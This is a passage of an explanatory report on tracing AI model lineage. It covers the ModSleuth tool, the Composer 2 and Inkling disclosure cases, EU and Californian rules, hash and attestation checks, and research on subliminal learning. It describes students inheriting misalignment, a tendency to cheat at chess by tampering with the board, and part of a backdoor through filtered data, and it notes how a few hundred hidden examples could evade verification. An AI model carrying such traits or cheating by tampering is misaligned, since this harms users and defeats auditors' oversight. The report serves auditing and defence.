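Developers can record most of this in existing file formats. SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, are used to list the components of software, and both now cover models and datasets. On Hugging Face, developers usually write model cards and dataset cards, which are text documents with a few structured fields at the top.

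| Format | Base model | Generating model | Prompts, settings and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | an "ancestorOf" link | a general "generates" link from the model to the dataset | free text |
| CycloneDX | a list of ancestors under "pedigree" | an optional description of how someone made the component | the same description |
| Model card | a "base_model" field | free text | free text |
| Dataset card | does not apply | free text | free text |

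All four let a developer name the model that generated the data, but none requires it. A free-text description works well enough when somebody writes one. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the dataset card for Nemotron-PrismMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the chip maker NVIDIA, identifies the three models that generated the problems. But the chain of records breaks wherever a developer leaves a model out, and software can't follow free text as reliably as a structured link.

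### Tracing dependencies through public documents

Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system that gives some idea of how much an auditor can recover from what developers already publish. They call a dependency direct if it affected the target model's training or weights. Base models, generators of examples and filters all count. The rule applies repeatedly, so if a text-recognition model extracted some of the training text from scanned pages, the data used to train that model is a direct dependency too.

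An indirect dependency is one that influenced the developers' decisions without entering training. For example, the developers may have used a model to evaluate early versions or explicitly copied a recipe from earlier work. The definition excludes models that appear only as a comparison and vague remarks such as "following common practice". It is still a very broad notion of ancestry, and many direct dependencies probably had no noticeable influence on the target.

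Models' roles are too varied for a fixed list of labels, so ModSleuth stores each link with a plain-language description, a rough category and the supporting passages. A model with two roles gets two entries. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote some of Olmo 3's training answers and judged others.

Current AI agents found the relevant passages more easily than they worked out which model each passage referred to. A paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B", a name that fits several releases, while the code loads one particular checkpoint. ModSleuth arranges names in an "identity lattice", with the model family at the top, partly specified versions below it and exact releases with web addresses at the bottom. It attaches each link to the most specific entry that the evidence supports. If a paper says only that "Olmo 3 32B" wrote some data, ModSleuth links the data to that name rather than to the base model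 or the version trained to reason. This is the right choice for a trait audit because those two models may behave quite differently.

The system runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in four steps:

1. Collect the official sources for a release (technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts) and group them by topic.
2. List every model and dataset they mention, in the original wording, and match each name to the lattice. For anything on Hugging Face, check the address and the listed parents automatically.
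3. Read the sources again and record each dependency with its evidence. Reject links without evidence, merge duplicates and flag contradictions, which go to a separate audit stage and, if necessary, to a person.
4. Repeat the process for every model and dataset found.

The researchers had hoped to compare the results with graphs made by hand. They gave up after spending many hours on a single model without getting close to a complete list. Instead, they counted how many of the reported links held up when another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the cited pages and searched the web for corroboration. They ran the same test on several general-purpose systems that had received one set of instructions:

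| System | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Super | DR Tulu | SmolLM3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 37 | 70 | 28 | 36 | 171 |
| Claude Code, single prompt | 91 | 78 | 37 | 69 | 275 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 87 | 75 | 44 | 77 | 283 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 59 | 156 | 46 | 53 | 314 |
| ModSleuth | 305 | 613 | 44 | 98 | 1,060 |

The total of 1,060 includes only links found while tracing each release on its own. The earlier breakdown by type used the larger total of 1,654, which adds links that ModSleuth found while investigating something else but that also lead to one of the four releases.

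Nearly all of the improvement comes from Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which have long and complicated pipelines. For DR Tulu, a smaller project from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-5.5 Pro found two more links than ModSleuth did. The researchers acknowledge that Claude models both extracted and verified the links, so a misreading that Claude is prone to could pass both stages.

### What the tracing found

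Some dependency chains were eight steps long. Between 75% and 82% of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release, so other organisations held most of the relevant records.

A paper can fail to name a teacher model, as probably happened with DR Tulu. The DR Tulu paper attributes its generated training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another Allen Institute system, whose code calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. Adhikesaven and colleagues conclude that DR Tulu depends on Claude. This is likely, though someone could have changed the default. A record of the checkpoint and dates, made when the data was generated, would have settled the question.

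Olmo 3's paper describes its preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) only in general terms, but the training script lists files whose names include the models that wrote the pairs, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. To identify the grader used in Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning, the researchers had to combine NVIDIA's paper with two cards. The grader was a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

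The researchers spoke to some of the developers afterwards and report that, to the best of their knowledge, only a few experts had known about the dependencies they highlight. In some cases, even the original developers had not known. An auditor therefore can't rely on interviews or on a developer's good faith, because a developer may sincerely deny that a model is in the lineage when someone else introduced it three datasets earlier.

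The graph also shows how much depends on a few models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appears 70 times as a generator, filter, rewriter or judge, and DeepSeek-R1 appears 43 times. The Qwen family reaches 167 other models and datasets, counting only direct steps into training. If someone discovered a hidden trait in one of these models, a graph like this would be the quickest way to list the successors worth testing.

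The Allen Institute remade several existing datasets with different teachers, apparently for licensing reasons, and auditors could use the resulting pairs to test for inherited traits. CraneMath, for example, follows the recipe of an earlier dataset called SwallowMath but uses Qwen3 instead of Llama to rewrite the text. To test whether students inherit something from Llama, an auditor could train one student on each dataset. The CraneMath student could serve as the control, because the two would differ mainly in the teacher.

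All these counts are lower bounds, because ModSleuth uses only official public sources. The four releases are among the best documented, so the share of dependencies it misses is presumably much larger for closed models. The counts also can't be used to rank developers, since a company that publishes nothing will appear to have no dependencies.

### Composer 2 and Inkling

Two releases from 2026 show how undocumented or partly documented predecessors are discovered. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, announced its Composer 2 model on 19 March. According to the blog heyuan110 (2026), the announcement mentioned neither the Kimi models nor Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes them. Two days later, a developer who posts as Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the configuration of Cursor's service.

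The identifier is an accidental provenance record that includes the name of the base model, Kimi K2.5. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. heyuan110 reports that Cursor then confirmed the connection, and that its co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

Kimi K2.5's licence requires prominent attribution from products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's revenue was about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month. Moonshot nevertheless publicly congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership.

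Cursor's Lee Robinson estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the estimate as a quarter of the pretraining. An auditor can't use either figure to determine how much of Composer's behaviour comes from Kimi, since a trait can survive extensive further training or disappear after very little. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, from the same Kimi checkpoint and used 85% of the total compute for its own training. An auditor who found a problem in that checkpoint would therefore have at least two models derived from it to examine.

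Thinking Machines Lab was more open about Inkling, its first model, but only in some of its documents. The company trained Inkling from scratch and released the weights in July 2026. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports from the company's release that the later training began with fine-tuning on synthetic data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, and then used most of its compute for reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that the company used Kimi data.

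The formal documentation for Inkling doesn't name Kimi as a source of training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists two Kimi models only to compare their benchmark scores with Inkling's. Its provenance section mentions only that some data was "synthetically generated or augmented". The company's general statement, *Training Data Documentation*, has one sentence under its synthetic data heading, which confirms that the company generates and uses such data. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in that statement (*Inkling*, 2026).

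An auditor who read only the card would have no reason to test Inkling for traits of Kimi K2.5. The announcement gives a reason, but it doesn't say which other models were teachers, how much text each teacher supplied or which prompts the company used. Because Inkling's weights are public, the methods for detecting undeclared teachers could help, but only if the company also released a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning or if the teachers' grammatical habits were enough to identify them.

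### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the training content for every general-purpose model they place on the EU market, including open models. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has two fields about predecessor models.

The "model dependencies" field is for models made by modifying another general-purpose model already on the EU market. The provider must name that model and link to its summary if there is one. A separate section covers synthetic data that the provider created, or had someone create, to train directly on another model's outputs, explicitly including distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must name each general-purpose model it used that is on the market and give information about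 any others, including its own unreleased models.

The form therefore covers the generating model by name, but not the system prompt, sampling settings, file hashes or training stage. It also has exceptions that matter for lineage:

- Providers don't have to report models that cleaned or enriched data. Llama's role in selecting SmolLM3's mathematical web pages would probably not appear.
- Synthetic datasets that are publicly available go in a different section, which asks for the name of the dataset and not of the model that wrote it.
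- Even the dataset's name is compulsory only for large datasets, meaning those above 3% of all the public data of the same kind. A public file with 1,000 answers from a teacher, which can be enough to distil a student, would fall far below that.

These gaps are understandable, because the Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. The Commission does mention distillation as something the public might want to know about, but as a competition issue rather than a safety issue.

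Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) for Inkling lists model dependencies as "N/A", which is defensible because the company did not modify anyone else's weights. The synthetic data section has one field for models on the market and another for all other models. The company gave a single answer to both, referring to "internal models and third party models" used for various tasks. The form asks for names, and the company had evidently been willing to name Kimi K2.5 elsewhere. The answer therefore seems to fall short of the form's requirements, unless Kimi K2.5 doesn't count as being on the EU market.

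The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives one summary an overall C+ for both transparency and usefulness. That summary's section on synthetic and other data scored about 64 out of 100 for transparency and 0 for comprehensibility.

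The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports ambiguous language about synthetic data despite the dedicated fields, and found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. A later count, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 more models that appear to need one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models mostly have a C or C+ for transparency, where a C+ is good by the standards of the field, and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, has the top grade for both. The page also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

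Kieran Maynard points out in *EU AI Act* that no central register of the summaries exists. An auditor who followed the links from one summary to the next would soon get stuck. Moonshot is on neither of the lab's lists, so the trail from Inkling would end at Kimi K2.5 even if Thinking Machines had named that model. Cursor is also missing from both lists. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If Robinson meant that Moonshot's share was a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. Cursor would then probably have to name Kimi in its own summary, if a coding model like Composer counts as general-purpose.

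The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also includes a more demanding model documentation form, which isn't made public. In it, a provider describes the models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. The AI Office and national authorities can request the form, and signatories agree to keep each version for ten years. The form is closer to what an auditor needs, but it lets the provider decide how precisely to identify a checkpoint.

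Thinking Machines has not signed the code. The Act requires similar documentation, but it exempts open models unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. With 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, Inkling's training comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

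California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training data. They only have to disclose whether they used synthetic data, though they may also say what they used it for. The headings of Thinking Machines' general data statement closely follow the law's list, and its one sentence on synthetic data appears to be all the law requires. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

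### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The simplest tool for checking a record's claims is a cryptographic hash of the data file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. If the hash in the record matches the hash of the auditor's copy, the auditor has the same file that the record describes. A match doesn't show that the developer trained on the file or that C wrote it.

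If a developer hashes only the whole file and then removes 500 faulty examples before training, the hash no longer matches, and the auditor can't tell whether 500 examples changed or all 50,000. Hashing each example separately solves this and adds very little overhead.

A digital signature links the hash to the developer, who signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool can enter signatures in a public log, which makes backdating difficult. An auditor learns from a valid signature that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these files and that nobody has altered them since.

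The holder of the key can still sign a false record. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 together with a description that left out Kimi, and every check would have passed. Signatures mainly protect against tampering by others. They also make it harder for a developer to change its account later, which is useful if the record was made before any dispute.

Attested training is meant to provide evidence of how a model was trained that doesn't depend on the developer's word. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program is a training script that also hashes its inputs and outputs, the resulting certificate records that this script, applied to the data with hash X, produced the weights with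 hash Y.

The certificate for B's training would show that the 50,000 answers were used, but not where they came from, unless C had also been running on such hardware when it wrote them. In that case, a second certificate would link C's weights to a file with hash X, and the auditor could connect the two certificates by the matching hash. In principle, an auditor could trace a whole lineage this way, but every developer in the chain would have to take part.

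The hardware is also less secure than this description suggests. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and physical access to the machine. This risk is tolerable for a customer renting a server from a large cloud company, but it is serious in an audit, where the person with physical access may be the developer whose claims the certificate is supposed to confirm.

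### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a check that doesn't depend on special hardware. They define a proof of training data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. They built on earlier work called proof of learning, in which a developer shows that it really carried out a training run. Their version works roughly as follows:

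1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents it from searching for a convenient seed afterwards.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It keeps the data in the order used, along with the code and settings, and commits to all of this by hash.
3. The verifier receives the whole transcript, checks the hashes and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
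4. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints and repeats them. Training from checkpoint 39 on the listed data should lead to checkpoint 40.
5. For the other segments, the verifier uses a cheaper memory test, which relies on the same effect as the training-order test: models remember recent training text best.

Suppose the model's average loss on the passages listed for segment 40 falls from 2.31 to 2.22 between the two checkpoints, while its loss on similar passages outside the training data falls only from 2.31 to 2.30. The extra drop suggests the listed passages were in that segment. If a tenth of them show no extra drop, the developer may have listed text it never used.

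The repeated segments can't match exactly, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. In experiments mostly on GPT-2, a small model, the researchers caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

The compute needed depends on how small a deception the verifier wants to catch. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer falsified 10 of them, repeating 20 random segments has only about an 18% chance of including a falsified one. To reach 95%, the verifier has to repeat about 260 segments, using roughly a quarter of the original compute. The memory test takes far less. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so testing 1% of the data at two checkpoints adds less than 1% to the original compute.

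Storage is the other main expense. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 140 terabytes. The verifier also needs the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which can make the total several times larger. Developers can't produce this data after training, so the method can't help with an existing model unless its developer saved everything.

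Small additions are the most worrying gap for a safety audit, because a few hundred examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. If a developer secretly mixes that many into a segment of a million, the weights will move only slightly, quite possibly by less than the tolerance. The memory test doesn't help, because it checks only the data the developer listed.

Later work has reduced the mismatch that a verifier must tolerate when repeating a training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the developer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and records the rounding direction for close cases. A verifier with a different processor can then reproduce the run exactly and would detect any unlisted example in a segment it repeats. The paper demonstrates this for GPT-2 and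 an image model on three types of NVIDIA processor. The verifier still has to repeat a segment to check it, so a single falsified segment in a long run remains hard to find.

The verifier also has to see the training data, which most companies treat as a trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting the developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) did this for an image model with 10 million parameters. Anyone could verify the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step of 16 images. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a model several thousand times smaller than a typical language model.

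Even a perfect proof of this kind would establish only that B learned from these 50,000 answers. The auditor would still have to trust the developer's claim that C wrote them. C's provider could supply the missing evidence by signing each answer it sends, together with the date and a checkpoint identifier. B's developer could then produce the signed answers, which would confirm that those answers came from C, but not that the rest of the training text came from somewhere else.

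## How traits pass through data that does not mention them

An auditor can read every line of the training text and still miss a trait that the text passes on. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in a July 2025 preprint, nine months before their *Nature* paper.

### Owls, numbers and misalignment

Their experiments with language models follow one design:

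1. Give a model a trait, with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write about something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics.
3. Remove every answer that refers to the trait. For numbers, remove everything that isn't a correctly formatted list.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining text, and test this student for the trait.

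In the best-known experiment, the teacher and student were both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and the teacher had a system prompt saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists such as "285, 574, 384", and the student was trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the student did so more than 60% of the time. Students trained on lists from the same model without the owl prompt showed no such rise.

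In a more worrying experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher on insecure code. This makes a model misaligned in general, so it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of teachers that were not misaligned. One answer, which Live Science used for its headline, recommended murder, although the training data never mentioned violence.

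The control students are the strongest part of this evidence because they show that fine-tuning on numbers can't by itself explain the change. But the researchers failed to pass on some traits, such as a tendency to seek wealth.

### Which pairs of models transfer traits

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on number lists from teachers with a different base model:

| Teacher | Student | Same starting weights? | Did the animal preference transfer? |
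|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 nano | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | yes | for some animals |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen2.5-7B | no | no |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1 nano | another of these three | apparently not | not reliably |
| GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o | the other of these two | reportedly yes | yes |

The three GPT-4.1 models have the same tokenizer, so differences in how they split numbers into tokens can't explain why traits failed to pass between them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have different names and came out about a year apart, but they apparently started from the same weights. An auditor who judged lineage by name would have got both cases wrong.

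The team found the same pattern in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave the teacher a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained the student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to recognise more than half of the digits, though it never saw a digit or a label, while a student with different starting weights did not.

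### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step in the direction d, which changes its weights to θ₀ + εd. For any input x, let J be the matrix of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The training step then changes the teacher's outputs on x by about εJd.

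The student tries to match those outputs. If it minimises the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by

s = ηε · JᵀJd

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

d · s = ηε · ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. The teacher's step was in the direction that most quickly reduced its training loss. A small student step that has a positive inner product with the teacher's step therefore reduces that loss for the student too, even though the student never saw the teacher's training data.

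A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. The model's preference for owls is b, and its output on number prompts is a + 0.5b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 0.10, so its number output rises to 0.05. The student is trained only on that 0.05 output. One training step with a step size of 1 raises the student's a by 0.05 and its b by 0.025, so its preference for owls is now a quarter as strong as the teacher's.

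Suppose the student comes from a different base, in which the number output is a − 0.5b. Matching the same 0.05 changes b to −0.025, so this student's preference for owls decreases. A shared base matters because it guarantees that the two models connect numbers and owls in the same way.

Real training breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The student usually learns from sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs, which adds noise, and the filter removes some of that text. Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps and normally uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, after which the inner product can be negative. In the main owl experiment, the teacher's weights had not changed, because its trait came from a system prompt, though the result also held with fine-tuned teachers. The theorem also gives no lower limit above zero for the size of the effect,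 so it helps explain subliminal learning but could not have been used to predict a rise from 12% to 60%.

### Divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed early on that entangled tokens carry the trait, meaning that making "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and training on "087" makes "owl" more probable. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) removed the entangled tokens from the training data and found that the trait still transferred.

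Researchers traced the transfer of traits to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. At most points in a list of numbers, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would write the same number. At a few points, two numbers are almost equally likely, and the teacher's trait determines which one it writes. When the researchers left these positions out of the student's training, the effect largely disappeared.

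This identifies where the signal is in the data, but doesn't explain why a student that learns to write 711 instead of 712 should start to like owls. It also doesn't give a clear prediction for full-scale training, except that reducing the influence of these few tokens should weaken the transfer.

### A steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to push its behaviour in some direction. The team found the teacher's vector by averaging its internal values with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt, then subtracting one average from the other. They found the student's vector by comparing its internal values before and after training.

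The two vectors became increasingly similar as the student trained. A student trained on ordinary numbers kept a similarity of only about 0.1. The team then tested whether the vectors cause the effect:

- Adding the teacher's vector to a model with no trait prompt produced number lists that passed on the trait.
- Removing the vector from a teacher that did have the trait prompt prevented nearly all of the transfer.
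- Resetting the student's internal values along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. When a steering vector could make the model prefer an animal, students usually picked up that preference from number lists too (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals). For four of the animals, neither steering nor the number lists had any effect.

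It also suggests why a shared base model matters. Adding an owl vector makes a model talk about owls, but it also has side effects on unrelated text, such as number lists, and these depend on the model. Filtering removes mentions of owls but leaves the side effects. The student can reproduce the side effects most easily by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about owls. Consistent with this, steering a model with its own trait vector made its own trait-influenced text easier to predict, but an OLMo model's vectors made a Qwen model's number lists harder to predict.

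A later result suggests that a single vector can't explain everything, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it does. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. The best steering vector they could find reached only 48.8%. When the count was higher than any in the vector's training data, the vector got no answers right, while the student got 11.1% right.

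### Is it an artifact of low-rank training?

Most of these experiments did not adjust all of the student's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has 8,192.

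Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists at many LoRA ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and then declined, and full fine-tuning produced none. If they were right, developers who train all of a model's weights would have little to worry about.

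Later experiments contradict this. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief's team used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, and that low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. A rank-1 student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

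With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The lists had to be different, because 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists did not have the same effect at higher ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. As the number of lists grows, memorising them becomes harder, and learning whatever makes the teacher write them becomes simpler.

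Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, got transfer under full fine-tuning with far fewer examples by giving the teacher its trait through a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. The groups also disagreed about whether transfer requires an optimiser like Adam or also works with plain gradient descent:

| Experiment | Source of the teacher's trait | Full fine-tuning | Plain gradient descent |
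|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | mainly prompt | no transfer | no transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | prompt | no transfer | transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | steering vector | transfer | transfer |
| Feng and colleagues, less data | prompt | no transfer (25,800 lists) | no transfer (10,000 lists) |
| Feng and colleagues, more data | prompt | transfer (500,000 lists) | transfer (100,000 lists) |

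Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about the strength of the signal and the amount of data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also gives evidence against the effect being an artifact of low-rank training. Its students were trained on 100,000 number lists from a model that handles both images and text. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 hardly reduced the effect on their answers, and fully fine-tuned students still produced cats more often than the original model.

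The other findings fit together fairly well. The trait affects the data at divergence tokens, and a steering vector approximates what the student learns from them well, at least for simple preferences. Even the results of Nief and colleagues support this, since below rank 64 the strongest direction in the learned correction was enough to produce most of the effect.

This is worrying for full-scale training because developers who distil a model often use hundreds of thousands of examples, roughly the number at which full fine-tuning began to transfer the trait. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly, so their figures show how much transfer is possible, not how much is typical. Their students also trained only on one teacher's lists. A real developer would mix these with text from other sources, which would probably dilute the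 signal. The effect also varies a lot between models. With prompted teachers, Morgulis and Hewitt found meaningful transfer in only one of the four models they tested.

### More than preferences

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous disposition than a fondness for cats could pass between models in the same way. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, such as overwriting the position on the board, and then trained students on number lists from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of an unsteered or randomly steered teacher. The team also transferred part of a backdoor.

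These students had more information than a typical distilled model, because they learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. In another experiment, the team taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text learned part of the skill, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained only on the sampled text explained none of it. Sequence distillation from a closed model may therefore carry less risk than logit distillation inside a company. Some risk remains, though, because the letter-counting student had only sampled text.

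### Transfer between different base models

Number lists rarely carry a trait from one base model to another, though Schrodi's team and later Feng and colleagues found weak transfer. Ordinary text can carry traits much more widely. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that filtered answers to everyday instructions can pass a liking for a country or a political figure between models from different companies.

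This is probably a different mechanism. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work showed that such answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and language models can often detect. A filter caught one answer that began "Oh, love, how dreadful", which sounds British without mentioning Britain. Any model trained on enough British English could pick up on thousands of slight hints like this, whatever its starting weights.

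An auditor therefore has two routes to consider. The first is through patterns specific to one model, which readers can't see but which mostly need the two models to share a base. The second is through faint hints in the text's meaning, which work between any two models but are at least partly visible. For a model like Inkling, which learned partly from Kimi K2.5's text but doesn't share its starting weights, the first route is unlikely to matter much, but traits could still pass through the second.

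### Searching the data for the trait

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in their datasets by reading examples and by asking language models to classify them. Neither approach worked reliably. When they put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it did not pick up the trait.

Filtering ordinary text hasn't worked much better. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that act on the data, including a language model told which preference to look for, and none reliably prevented the transfer. Another defence, a classifier trained on labelled examples of five kinds of data, four with a hidden preference and one without, identified the right kind about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

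A classifier with about 30% accuracy across five kinds of example is useless for deciding which examples to delete, but it could be enough to flag a whole dataset. If it performs equally well on all five kinds, it should label about 300 of 1,000 examples correctly, while guessing would give 200 with a standard deviation of about 13. However, the auditor needs labelled examples of the same trait to train such a classifier.

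If the auditor has the teacher's weights and suspects a particular trait, there is another way to test the whole dataset. Text that a model writes under a prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than without it. For text written without the prompt, the reverse is true. The auditor can therefore calculate, for each list y,

log p(y | "You love owls") − log p(y | no such prompt)

and check whether the average is above or below zero. Suppose the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.5. One list would reveal nothing, but over 10,000 lists the standard error is 0.005, so the average is four standard errors above zero. Filtering could shift the average slightly. Aden-Ali and colleagues use a similar score for a different purpose, to select existing examples that will give a student a chosen trait.

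Morgulis and Hewitt's method doesn't require guessing the trait first. They freeze the base model and train a single steering vector to make the suspicious data more probable. In their tests, the trained vector closely resembled the one used to steer the teacher. They then added the trained vector to the model's internal values on neutral prompts and had a language model summarise what the answers had in common. The summaries accurately described the hidden trait. This is the most promising approach so far, but they developed it on data from steered teachers, where the signal is unusually strong and has exactly the form the method is designed to detect.

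An auditor can also test the data by training a student on it. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest using a very low rank, because such students picked up the preference from only 10,000 lists. If a rank-1 student acquires a trait and a control student trained on comparable text from another source does not, the data carries the trait, although the developer's own training may not have transferred it.

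### What lineage adds

These tests take too long to run on every dataset for every possible trait, so lineage helps an auditor decide where to start. The risk is highest when the teacher and student share a base, which is common because companies often use one version of a model to write training data for the next. For example, Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint. If Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on text from Composer 2, a trait could have passed between them through data that looks harmless. An auditor can confirm a shared base by comparing weights, and should then test the student for every trait known in the teacher, whatever the data looks like.

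These tests have to be broad because a transferred trait can be easy to miss. One of the students that Nief and colleagues trained to prefer wolves named them 97.9% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 0.9% of the time with a different one. An auditor should therefore use the training prompt if the records include it. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when telling a story.

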